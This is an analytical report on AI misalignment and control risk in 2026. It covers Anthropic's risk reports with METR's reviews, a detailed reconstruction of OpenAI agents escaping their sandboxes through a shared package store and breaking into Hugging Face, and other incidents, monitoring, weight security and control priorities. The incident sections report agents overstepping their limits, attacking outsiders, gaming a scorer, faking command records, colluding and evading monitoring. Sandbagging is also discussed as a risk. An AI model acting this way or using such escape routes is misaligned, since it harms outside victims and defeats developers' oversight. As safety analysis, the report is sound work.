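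Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". It based this on claims that Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same across conversations.

METR agreed that the risk was low, both overall and for each of the nine pathways, but it didn't accept all of the report's arguments. Models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and monitors can read it. METR thought Opus 4 could have simple misaligned thoughts without writing them down, and that the tests in the report wouldn't necessarily reveal them. It considered this unlikely, partly because earlier models had shown no sign of it, and thought a model with such limited abilities couldn't do much harm this way.

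The two also disagreed about whether an AI would pretend to be less capable than it was. Anthropic thought this would serve few purposes, because people give a more capable model more work and so more chances to do damage. METR pointed out that a model might prefer to hide its abilities and wait for a better chance. Much of Anthropic's argument rested on how poorly Opus 4 did on hard tasks, and those results would be evidence of danger if the model had done badly on purpose.

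METR saw much more than the public did. Anthropic gave it the full report, an internal review, data from earlier safety tests and written answers to questions, and let it interview staff. METR judged Anthropic's cuts to the public version to be small and mostly reasonable. METR's criticism improved the report. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant problems and 17 minor ones, while the final version listed three significant problems and nine minor ones.

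### From "very low" to "low"

The inability of AI models to work alone for more than tens of minutes is only a temporary reason to consider them safe. By spring 2026, Mythos Preview's time horizon was at least 16 hours. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the risk from that model as very low, but higher than for previous models. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August the company raised its risk estimate for misalignment in high-stakes situations to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The new rating also covered Model 2, an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos and that Anthropic didn't plan to release.

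The first claim in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, the ability to undermine oversight deliberately without getting caught. Previously, the first claim was that the models are bad at long tasks. Much of the rest of the report depends on the new claim, because the absence of bad behaviour in tests and records is good evidence of safety if the models can't hide such behaviour, but very weak evidence if they can. The report lists among its limitations that Anthropic may have underestimated these capabilities.

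Anthropic treats reversible and irreversible harms separately, and a hypothetical example shows why. Suppose monitoring catches 20% of an AI's sabotage attempts. If the AI needs ten attempts to do serious damage, the company has an 89% chance of catching at least one, so even quite poor monitoring can work. But if a single success is enough, as it might be with an escape, the AI has an 80% chance of evading detection on its first attempt.

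In the report, Anthropic also considers catastrophic harm less likely from outside use of its models than from internal use. This comparison agrees with Greenblatt's ranking, but it covers only hosted models, not open-weight ones.

METR's *Progress Report* of June 2026 found that agents inside four leading companies could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation or protect it from a determined effort to shut it down. The scenario Greenblatt describes, in which an AI has a quarter of the company's chips, was therefore still some way off at that time.

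### What outsiders can check

Anyone with suitable hardware can repeat Palisade's experiment, since the code and the records of the runs are public. They can also use a better-protected server, remove the second agent or try a newer open model, and publish the result without asking permission. Outsiders can test open-weight models particularly well because they have the same model an attacker would have.

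Outside groups can use rented machines to test what happens after a closed model's weights get out, but they can't directly test whether the model could get them out, because that depends on the passwords, network limits and alarms at one company. They could build an imitation of that company's systems and watch a model try to escape. If the model failed, the real company might still have a weakness that the imitation lacked.

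The risk of sabotage is harder still to assess, because the same model can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another. An assessor needs to know which agents can change training data, who reads their code before it is used, how much of their work the monitors cover, and what the monitors have found. Only the company has that information. More thorough testing of a model's public version doesn't provide it, and Model 2 has no public version.

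How much outside reviews help depends on what companies allow. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 and published both reviews, with an account of what had changed between them. It recommended the review of the original version, so readers could see what METR thought before Anthropic made any revisions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the August report, and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to remove any part of the review or stop its publication, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Zvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* says METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk is low.

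That agreement carries less weight than METR's in 2025, when the reviewers could ask for evidence that wasn't in the report. Someone who reads only the report can't discover an incident that the company left out, though they can find a gap in the argument. Jurkovic and colleagues expect the terms of review to change, since Anthropic has announced wider access for independent evaluators.

Even an outside reviewer with full access can't check what an agent did if nobody recorded it. In October 2026 Anthropic filed documents with the US financial regulator for a planned sale of shares. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Warns Its Own AI Could Undermine Safety Research* reports that, according to the filing, the company's monitoring doesn't cover every internal and external deployment and may miss subtle misbehaviour spread across many actions.

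## What the incidents of 2025 and 2026 show

In July 2026, OpenAI took a week to discover that its agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, even though it had records of most of what they were doing. The attack is probably the best-documented case of AI agents defying their developer's intentions outside a staged experiment. OpenAI published a technical report on it in August. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and reasoning at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

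### From an impossible task to 700 attackers

On 7 July, OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test with 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve hidden text, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI had switched off the filters that stop its public models from hacking, because it wanted to measure the agents' full ability. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated computer environment, and had no approved way to contact the other agents or the open internet. But they could all fetch software from the same package store.

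Many of the tasks were probably impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs can't be broken into through the intended flaw, and 198 of the tasks have never been solved by any OpenAI model. On 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible noticed that it could create folders in the package store and that other agents could see the folders' names. It used a folder name to ask for help. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in this way. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

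About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model. OpenAI had trained this model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and did not plan to release it. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can also use, though with more safeguards.

The agents organised themselves quickly. One gave out hundreds of assignments, and the agents that received them often delegated parts of the work. Some agents looked for others with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that could ruin their own results but would teach the group something.

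On 10 July, an agent found login credentials for 14 Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them. Early the next morning, it uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server return its own private files. By the afternoon, agents could run commands on the company's servers. About 700 agents eventually joined the attack. They ran code on 41 production workers (programs that process datasets), gained administrator-level access to a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for the company's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging.

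*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces the summary of Hugging Face's own timeline of the attack. According to the timeline, the only customer content the attackers opened was five datasets that seemed connected with hacking tests. The company recovered about 17,600 of the attackers' actions, covering four and a half days.

The models ran on OpenAI's hardware throughout, but their commands also ran on Hugging Face's servers and in a sandbox that someone had rented from Modal, a cloud company. The agents broke into the sandbox and used it as a base. On Hugging Face's machines, they installed a small program that checked for new instructions every five seconds. If OpenAI had stopped the models, the program would have received no more instructions from them.

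OpenAI didn't know about the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were responsible, twelve days after they reached the internet. It had noticed parts of the problem much earlier, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported.

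| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package store, after two weeks of leaving one another notes there | An internal team saw notes and forbidden internet access at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the store | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym; the on-call team advised that the test need not stop |
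| 4–5 July | Crashed the store with their traffic | Took it offline, then rebuilt it |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | Had restarted the hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not know |
| 19 July | Gained administrator rights over an OpenAI cluster | Received an alert at 12:03 UTC and began stopping the tests at 17:37 |

The decision on 27 June is the hardest to excuse, because the staff who investigated knew that agents were using the store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response had not understood why the messages mattered even after the crash in July.

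An off switch helps much less if the AI works faster than the people deciding whether to use it. On 19 July, five and a half hours passed between the alarm and the shutdown. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, took full control of a machine outside their container and created an administrator account. Near the end, one of them also solved its hacking task in the intended way.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, credits the detection to a system that uses language models to pick out serious security alerts. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether OpenAI's own data was affected. OpenAI's connection to the attack became clear on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because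 of the attack.

OpenAI has since expanded its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning. The company says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the system needed to catch, and the next incident may look different.

### What the agents wanted

Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to steal the answers to the test, and OpenAI's report also describes them as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their answers would be scored, so that they could fool the scorer. The agents didn't need to steal the flags, because within hours of finding each other they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would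 read the record of their actions and reject a flag they had obtained in the wrong way.

OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer. The agents could have had full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated.

The account by Wijk and colleagues is stronger evidence about the agents' motive than Hugging Face's, because they had about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and private reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from actions alone. But most of the records were far too long for people to read, so the investigators gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They didn't catch it lying, but they couldn't rule out that it had.

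Neither account suggests that the agents wanted to harm Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But the agents' reasoning shows that many knew the attack was outside their task and considered it unethical. More than 90% of those active on the message board when the attack took off joined in anyway, though at least one judged it malicious and refused.

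The instructions had told them to use only the intended flaw. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI did not publish the exact wording, which makes it harder for others to judge how much the prompt contributed.

Training probably contributed as well. OpenAI found that the internal model had increasingly learned to cheat and to probe its surroundings, because training sometimes unintentionally rewarded it for doing so. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the hidden program, copied it and received the reward.

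These incidents make it easier to believe that copies of a model could coordinate, as Hubinger's sabotage story requires. OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated, but they found a way to communicate, and some gave up their own chance of success to help the group. They also learned to fake the records of their commands, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small tests of this technique. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents' stated purpose was to fool the automated scorer, not people.

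The agents were not discreet, however. Their traffic crashed a server, and they left tens of thousands of messages where staff could find them. An AI that wanted to sabotage research for months would have to be much quieter. These agents weren't trying to hide from people, so the incident is little evidence of how well they could hide if they tried.

### Whether agents took over much of OpenAI

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made a stronger claim at a summit in November 2026. According to the Hindustan Times, he said that agents had escaped, broken into Hugging Face, then come back and taken control of "a large part of OpenAI as well". He also said that OpenAI had lost control of a big chunk of its computing infrastructure.

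OpenAI's report supports some of this. By 13 July, agents had administrator control of the package store. On 19 July, they gained the same control over a cluster connected to it, where they read secrets that included credentials for the company's security monitoring. They also took over servers that the hacking test depended on, and may have exposed a small part of the research system to the internet. OpenAI had to rebuild the whole cluster, along with its database and storage.

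But the report gives no figure for how much of OpenAI's hardware this involved. It describes one research environment and the systems around it. According to the report, customer data and products were unaffected. It doesn't describe agents taking over the large accelerator clusters used to train new models, so Russell's "large part" goes beyond the published evidence. That evidence comes almost entirely from OpenAI, because the independent investigation excluded the attack on the company's own systems.

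"Came back" is also misleading. OpenAI says a different internal model regained administrator access on 19 July, in a separate test. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, the company's next model. It found keys and code that earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to create new administrator credentials.

This supports the case for worrying about AI inside the developer more than Russell's version does. Greenblatt and Hubinger worry that one generation of AI could leave behind something that helps the next escape control. Here, one model gained access through what another had left behind six days earlier, though there is no sign that the first agents planned this. OpenAI had not cleaned up because it did not yet know what had happened.

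### Other incidents

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents from its cybersecurity evaluations. According to the Hindustan Times, somebody had mistakenly connected the models to the internet, so they didn't have to break out. An early version of Opus 4.6 read a stranger's personal information after trying and failing to abort. Opus 4.7, which was supposed to attack a fictional company, reached a real one with a similar name, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before backing off. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which real systems then installed.

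These cases differ importantly from OpenAI's, where most of the agents carried on although they knew the attack was out of bounds. An agent that attacks a real company because it thinks the company is part of an exercise might stop once that mistake is corrected. Two of Anthropic's four models showed some restraint, but four cases, which Anthropic itself found and described, are a poor basis for comparing its models with OpenAI's.

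UK AISI also recorded unwanted behaviour in August. Models tried to get what they needed through *social engineering*, which means manipulating people instead of breaking into computers. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 recorded actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, but the difference is harder to interpret without the number of attempts each model had. Leike thought a model might escape this way, but nothing in the Hindustan Times account suggests that these models were trying to obtain model weights.

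An older incident looks more like the beginning of autonomous replication. In December 2025, researchers working with ROME, an agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, reported that it had made unauthorised attempts to mine cryptocurrency and to set up a connection that would let an outside server reach it through a firewall. Mining is one way an escaped AI might pay for chips. But ROME only attempted these things, and neither attempt shows that it was trying to survive on its own.

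On 18 November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent wrote them after the system had reset its *context*, the text it was working from, but never ran them or sent an email. OpenAI suspects, but isn't sure, that the cause was safety training meant to make models resist hidden instructions from attackers.

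In the table, "not stated" means that the Hindustan Times account doesn't give the detail.

| Incident | Where the model ran | Where it acted | Did weights leave the developer? | Who noticed or disclosed it | How it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's research systems | Hugging Face, a rented sandbox at Modal, and OpenAI | No report of it | Hugging Face | Many runs ended for an unknown reason; Hugging Face locked out the rest |
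| Attack on OpenAI's cluster, July 2026 | OpenAI's research systems | The same systems | No report of it | OpenAI's monitoring | Staff stopped the tests and rebuilt the cluster |
| Anthropic's four incidents, 2026 | Anthropic's evaluations; hardware not stated | Outside accounts and systems | No report of it | Anthropic | One model backed off; the rest not stated |
| UK AISI's tests, August 2026 | Not stated | People whom the models tried to manipulate | No report of it | UK AISI | Not stated |
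| Alibaba's ROME, December 2025 | Not stated | Attempted mining and an outside connection | No report of it | Researchers working with ROME | Not stated |
| OpenAI's email scripts, 2026 | Not stated | Nowhere | No report of it | OpenAI | The agent never ran the scripts |

### Whether any weights escaped

None of these accounts describes a model copying its own weights out of its developer's systems, but that doesn't rule it out. The evidence is weakest for OpenAI, where agents had the most access. OpenAI's technical report doesn't show that the weights stayed on its servers. It says staff had locked down the internal model's weights by 23 July, but doesn't say whether agents could have reached them before then.

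Wijk and colleagues can't fill this gap, because their investigation covers events only through 13 July, before agents gained control of the cluster. The largest transfer whose size OpenAI gives was a 731-megabyte file that agents brought in from Hugging Face. A terabyte of weights is almost 1,400 times as large. Moving that much data out would have been harder, and perhaps easier to notice, but the agents had twelve days of internet access.

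OpenAI also had trouble keeping track of its own copies of the model. By 23 July, staff had reported that everything running on that family of models was shut down. Six days later, OpenAI found and shut down another version still in light use. A company that can overlook a model its own staff are running could also overlook one that an AI had started, though nobody has suggested that this version was a rogue deployment.

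The accounts contain no comparable case in which a private user lost control of a downloaded model. ROME comes closest, because Alibaba built it on the architecture of its Qwen3 models, which have public weights. But researchers working with the agent reported the behaviour, so the case doesn't show what happens when people run a downloaded model without supervision.

### An argument for both sides

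The attack on Hugging Face seems at first to support the view that the main danger lies inside the developer. An unreleased model carried out most of it on OpenAI's own hardware. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI later found that running its models with the instructions and surrounding software of its public products could make them more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during this test. If research use generally has weaker safeguards than public use, the most capable models may be running with the weaker safeguards.

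But many of these incidents come from hacking tests, and developers and government institutes are the ones who run such tests on frontier models. They give agents difficult targets and often switch off the safeguards. Unsurprisingly, the resulting incidents happen under their supervision, which is weak evidence about where a model would be most dangerous in ordinary use.

The attack also does not test the main claims about internal AI. OpenAI reports neither the large-scale secret use of chips that Greenblatt fears nor the corrupted safety research that worries Hubinger. Its agents did plant doctored test software in the package store, but the company found no evidence that the software ran in any other work. The most serious harm OpenAI describes outside its own research systems was to Hugging Face.

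People who worry more about escape can point to how badly containment failed. The agents got past OpenAI's network limits through previously unknown flaws. Staff rebuilt the package store, but agents reached the internet again within a day of the tests resuming. An escaping AI would need to do something similar before it could copy out its weights.

Leike wanted good evidence that a model able to escape wouldn't try. These agents had an opportunity to get at least partway to escaping, and there is no report that they tried to copy themselves. This is slightly reassuring about their goals, but less so about other models, because the agents' behaviour depended so much on the task. Agents that would break into a company to pass a test might well copy their own weights if that helped them pass.

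The attack also gives some idea of what people could do with open-weight models of similar ability. OpenAI expects attackers to deliberately use groups of agents like these. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, the lag reported by UK AISI, they would match the hacking ability of July 2026's closed models between November 2026 and February 2027, though these dates are only a rough guide.

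Cost might not be much of an obstacle. AISI paid $46 for one long run with GLM-5.2, and at that price 700 runs would cost about $32,000. Some of OpenAI's agents ran for days with much larger budgets, so a real attack could cost many times more, though probably still far less than a bid for global power would.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. In the same two weeks, OpenAI's agents used flaws in one package store to attack another company and to gain control of systems inside OpenAI. Better isolation of that store would have made both harder. An AI that gets past its developer's controls can become a danger inside the developer or outside it, depending on its goals and which systems it can reach.

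### Incidents that nobody has to report

Companies and researchers found most of these cases while studying their own agents, and chose to publish them. Someone who runs an open-weight model on private hardware may keep no records, may not notice that an agent has gone wrong, and usually has no reason to tell anyone. The victim may also be unable to find out which model was responsible. Hugging Face identified the model behind its attack only by comparing information with OpenAI, and might never have done so if the agents had belonged to a private user.

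The effect on the public record could be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 serious incidents happen inside companies and 50 involve private users of open-weight models. If the public learns of 80% of the first kind and 4% of the second, it will hear about eight inside companies and two outside. Incidents would then appear four times as common inside companies, when they were five times as common outside.

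A count of incidents doesn't solve this. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported loss-of-control incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 in March. OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack during those 30 days, and the admission may have made people more likely to look for such incidents and report them. The count also leaves out incidents that nobody reported.

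Companies can leave things out too. OpenAI decided which dates the independent investigators could cover and could remove any non-public information from their report except the broad terms of the work. Wijk and colleagues say the removals hid nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They praise OpenAI for sharing so much data and inviting them back twice. But they acknowledge that, while drafting and editing, they knew a report could discourage other companies from letting investigators in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls.

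According to The Decoder, METR wants outside investigators of serious incidents to examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, work that could take weeks or months. The investigation at OpenAI took six days on site and covered neither question.

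## How the answer changes security and monitoring

After July 2026, OpenAI spent weeks isolating its research systems and monitoring more of its agents. These measures made sense because the agents had misbehaved on the company's own hardware. They would do little to stop a spy who had permission to read the weights, and nothing about a model that another company had already published. No developer or government can build every defence at once, so it matters which danger they address first.

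### Watching AI inside the company

If the danger is an AI doing research inside the developer, narrow permissions are an obvious defence. An agent that writes code for one experiment does not need to read the weights or alter another team's training run. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, calls such rules *security invariants*, meaning properties of the company's systems that should always hold. Another example is that the monitoring system covers every agent in internal use. An AI that breaks an important invariant may be able to do almost anything afterwards.

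An AI might need only a few actions to break a security measure, so Greenblatt thinks it is sometimes worth blocking a suspicious action until someone has reviewed it. Every blocked action leaves an agent, and perhaps a whole project, waiting. Most sabotage of research would take many actions, and reviewers can usually check those later without holding up the work.

Records of compute use would make a large rogue deployment harder to hide. In the earlier example, a cluster had 100,000 accelerators and each copy of the model needed eight. If the company couldn't explain 5% of its chip time, 625 hidden copies could be running. Cutting the unexplained share to 0.5% would lower that to 62, the same number that the escaped model ran. But the records help only if they're accurate, so somebody must also check that approved jobs match their descriptions.

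The company also has to know which models it is running. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 article, lists several kinds that the public may never hear about, including models without safeguards that staff use for testing and models that researchers train to cheat or deceive so that they can study the behaviour. It recommends that companies keep an inventory of these models and protect the riskiest ones better than they protect their best public model. Keeping an inventory may be harder than it sounds, since OpenAI took six days in July to find a version it had overlooked.

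Monitoring is meant to catch unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards while staff can still intervene. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the company's earlier monitoring did not cover all the training and other runs in which models used tools. OpenAI estimates that the expanded system needs about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

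Even expensive monitoring can miss problems. In a pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified the fixes. Anthropic says its pre-release checks did not detect misalignment as severe as its own incidents revealed, and that monitoring becomes harder to improve as models advance.

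Better-behaved models would make monitoring less critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a very hard or impossible task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. That is a large improvement, but the test resembled an incident OpenAI already knew about. A later addition to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

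### Keeping the weights in

People who worry most about escape or theft want to protect the model's weights. The standard reference is a study by RAND (2024), a US research organisation. The study drew on interviews with experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and identified 38 kinds of attack that could help somebody steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff. It defined five security levels, based on which attackers each level should be able to stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

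| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, logs of all sensitive actions |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying them difficult |
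| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Limits, built into the hardware, on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network, except those in production use |

The experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk, but RAND's measures don't address them until SL3. Strength in one area doesn't make up for weakness in another, because a thief needs only one way in. A company with excellent software security can still lose its weights if someone bribes an engineer or finds a forgotten copy on a less secure machine.

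*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading AI companies at roughly SL3 in 2026, with some measures from SL4. If that is right, they could probably stop a criminal gang, but not a determined state. In 2024, RAND thought that SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first attempt to write detailed requirements for that level for AI data centres.

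RAND's measures were meant to stop human thieves, but many would also hinder an AI trying to copy itself out. Limits on outgoing data look attractive because the file is equally large in both cases. An internal research system that produces 10,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes each, needs to send out only 40 kilobytes a second. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would take 289 days to copy out. But a public service that produces 10 million tokens a second needs a limit a thousand times higher, and the same file could be copied out in about seven hours.

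These rates are invented, but they suggest one reason RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about the idea. Some thought such limits were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and would severely harm it. The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on no more than a few dozen, but others thought so small a number was unnecessary or unworkable.

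A limit on outgoing data doesn't stop a rogue copy that stays in the data centre, and it can't protect the ideas behind a model. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a person can pass on some of these ideas in a brief conversation. A rival that learned them would still need chips and data to train its own model, but it might catch up without stealing any weights.

### Preparing for models that anyone can run

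If open-weight models are the main danger, the developer's last chance to prevent harm comes before release. It can test the model by training it to be as dangerous as possible, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, and keep the weights private if the result is too capable. After release, as RAND notes, securing any particular copy is pointless. Money is then better spent protecting the people and systems that attackers might target with the model.

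For cyberattacks, this mostly means finding and fixing flaws faster. *Closing the AI Security Gap* says the time between discovering a flaw and confirming a way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A hospital that installs updates monthly could once have been reasonably safe, but may now be exposed for most of the month.

AI companies can help by looking for flaws themselves. While testing its own defences in the autumn of 2026, OpenAI found a dangerous flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that much web software uses. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, before anybody knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. The Straits Times reports that they released one after OpenAI told them about the flaw. Everyone who used Brotli then had to install the update, which is the slow part of many repairs.

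Biological defences take much longer to build. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse requests for known pathogens, but a software update can't supply vaccines or a stockpile of masks. That is a strong reason to start building these defences before open models can help a novice make a biological weapon. Waiting for proof that they can would use up most of the four-to-seven-month lag.

Much of this work is useful wherever the AI is running. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that a country competing in AI should make resilience and risk management core parts of its strategy. A hospital that can keep treating patients while its computers are down is better protected against an escaped model, a criminal using an open-weight model, and an internal research model that has broken out of a test.

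### Measures that overlap and conflict

Protecting the weights and preventing rogue internal deployments often require the same engineering. If agents can use a model only through a controlled interface, they can't send its weights elsewhere or use them to run an unmonitored second copy. Better network isolation also helps with both. A company that hasn't decided which danger is greater could sensibly start with these measures.

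Secrecy is harder to reconcile with oversight. RAND's SL4 includes treating details of weight security as sensitive, restricting third-party access, and putting preventing leaks ahead of the organisation's other goals. A company that adopted these measures could become very hard for outsiders to examine, and they already know least about its internal models.

Acharya and Delaney's *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls for more security and more outside visibility into companies' internal AI systems. It argues that companies use their most powerful systems internally for months before release, and that current security is probably too weak to stop advanced attackers, including states. It recommends that the US government evaluate more of these internal systems and give the companies intelligence about threats.

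The two aims are compatible if evaluators follow the same security rules as staff. To judge the risk of sabotage, an evaluator needs to know what agents are allowed to do and what the monitors have caught, but doesn't need a copy of the weights. Research methods are harder to keep secret, because anyone who checks AI-written research will see the methods in it. A company therefore has a better security reason to hide its research than to hide how many agents it runs or how closely it watches them.

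Using AI for security creates another conflict. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. This could be the only way to keep up with attackers who use AI. But someone who thinks the main danger is AI inside the developer will worry about giving models control over the company's defences, which is how Agent-4 gains much of its power in *AI 2027*. *Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests that companies might use AI to decide which internal models need closer testing, but warns that the models could collude.

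Testing open models before release can also add to the danger inside the developer. To find out how dangerous a model could become, the developer has to make a dangerous version, which is a tempting target for thieves until someone deletes it. The article includes these versions among the internal models that may need extra protection.

Restrictions on hosted models can make it harder for people outside the developer to defend their systems. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it wanted in the long run, and at first gave only a small group of testers access for advanced security work. This keeps Astra's best hacking abilities away from criminals, but also from most people trying to repair their own systems. Hugging Face ran into a similar problem in July and needed an open-weight model to get around it.

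### How Greenblatt's ranking depends on a pause

Greenblatt's list for Redwood Research puts stopping or catching rogue internal deployments first. Getting useful, unsabotaged work from AIs that may be misaligned comes next, followed by preventing escapes and other security failures. He assumes that the developer is willing to pause for about six months to reduce the risk from misalignment. With much less or much more willingness, he would change the order:

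| How long the developer would pause | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much less than six months | Useful work | Rogue internal deployments | Escape |
| About six months | Rogue internal deployments | Useful work | Escape |
| More than five years | Rogue internal deployments | Escape (he would "potentially" move it up) | Useful work |

If a company has little will to address safety, preventing rogue internal deployments may be infeasible. Prevention requires changes across the company, from permissions to how every team runs its jobs, and a company in a hurry may refuse to make them. A single team might still get some good safety research out of the AIs. Preventing escape also matters less in this case, because the company won't pause development and so an escaped AI can't undermine a pause.

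Greenblatt wants useful work from controlled AIs because he hopes people can use it to develop a somewhat more capable AI that they can trust, and then hand the remaining work over to that AI. This plan fails if the controlled AIs sabotage the safety research. He would start with research that people can check easily and leave fuzzy conceptual questions until later, because sabotage there would be much harder to spot.

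His own worst case shows a weakness in his ranking for hurried companies. An AI that controlled the data centre could corrupt the research the company was relying on, and perhaps the programs that checked it. Putting useful work first therefore makes sense only if some of that work would survive a failure to stop rogue deployments, which is more likely if people can repeat the important experiments on separate machines.

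With a pause of more than five years, developers would have time to do safety research slowly and would depend less on AI help. Preventing an escape would matter more, because they would lose more if an escaped AI made the pause unworkable. Greenblatt would still want AIs to do the work that helps prevent escapes.

Large side effects of approved work, including AIs hacking outsiders, are near the bottom of the list. Greenblatt thought these were plausibly very easy to prevent if the company did any reasonable monitoring of its AIs. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked an outsider when the company wasn't monitoring every run that used tools. This doesn't refute Greenblatt, but it shows that a leading company can fail to do something he considered easy.

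### What OpenAI and Anthropic paused

The incidents of 2026 led both companies to pause some of their work. Several of the pauses affected *reinforcement learning*, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns rewards, which can include cheating.

| What the company paused | For how long | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | Resumed by 18 August |
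| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Restarted under new security rules |
| OpenAI: training and internal use of its frontier models, after an agent reached the internet in September | 11 days | Resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic: outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Several weeks | Resumed by 31 August, according to Reuters |
| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models | Several weeks | Mostly resumed by 31 August |

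None of these pauses stopped all of a company's research. In August, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and product work. On 1 September, after restarting its largest run, it was still holding back some smaller experimental ones. At Anthropic, some high-risk training tasks were waiting for manual review or better monitoring tools at the end of August, according to OODA Loop.

News outlets read Anthropic's announcement differently. Reuters reported that the outside hacking tests had resumed, while Gizmodo wrote that the company hadn't said when it would lift the pause. Anthropic was also late to disclose that it had paused anything. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had said in mid-August that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report. The training pause may already have been under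 way by then, since it lasted several weeks and followed incidents that Anthropic disclosed in late July.

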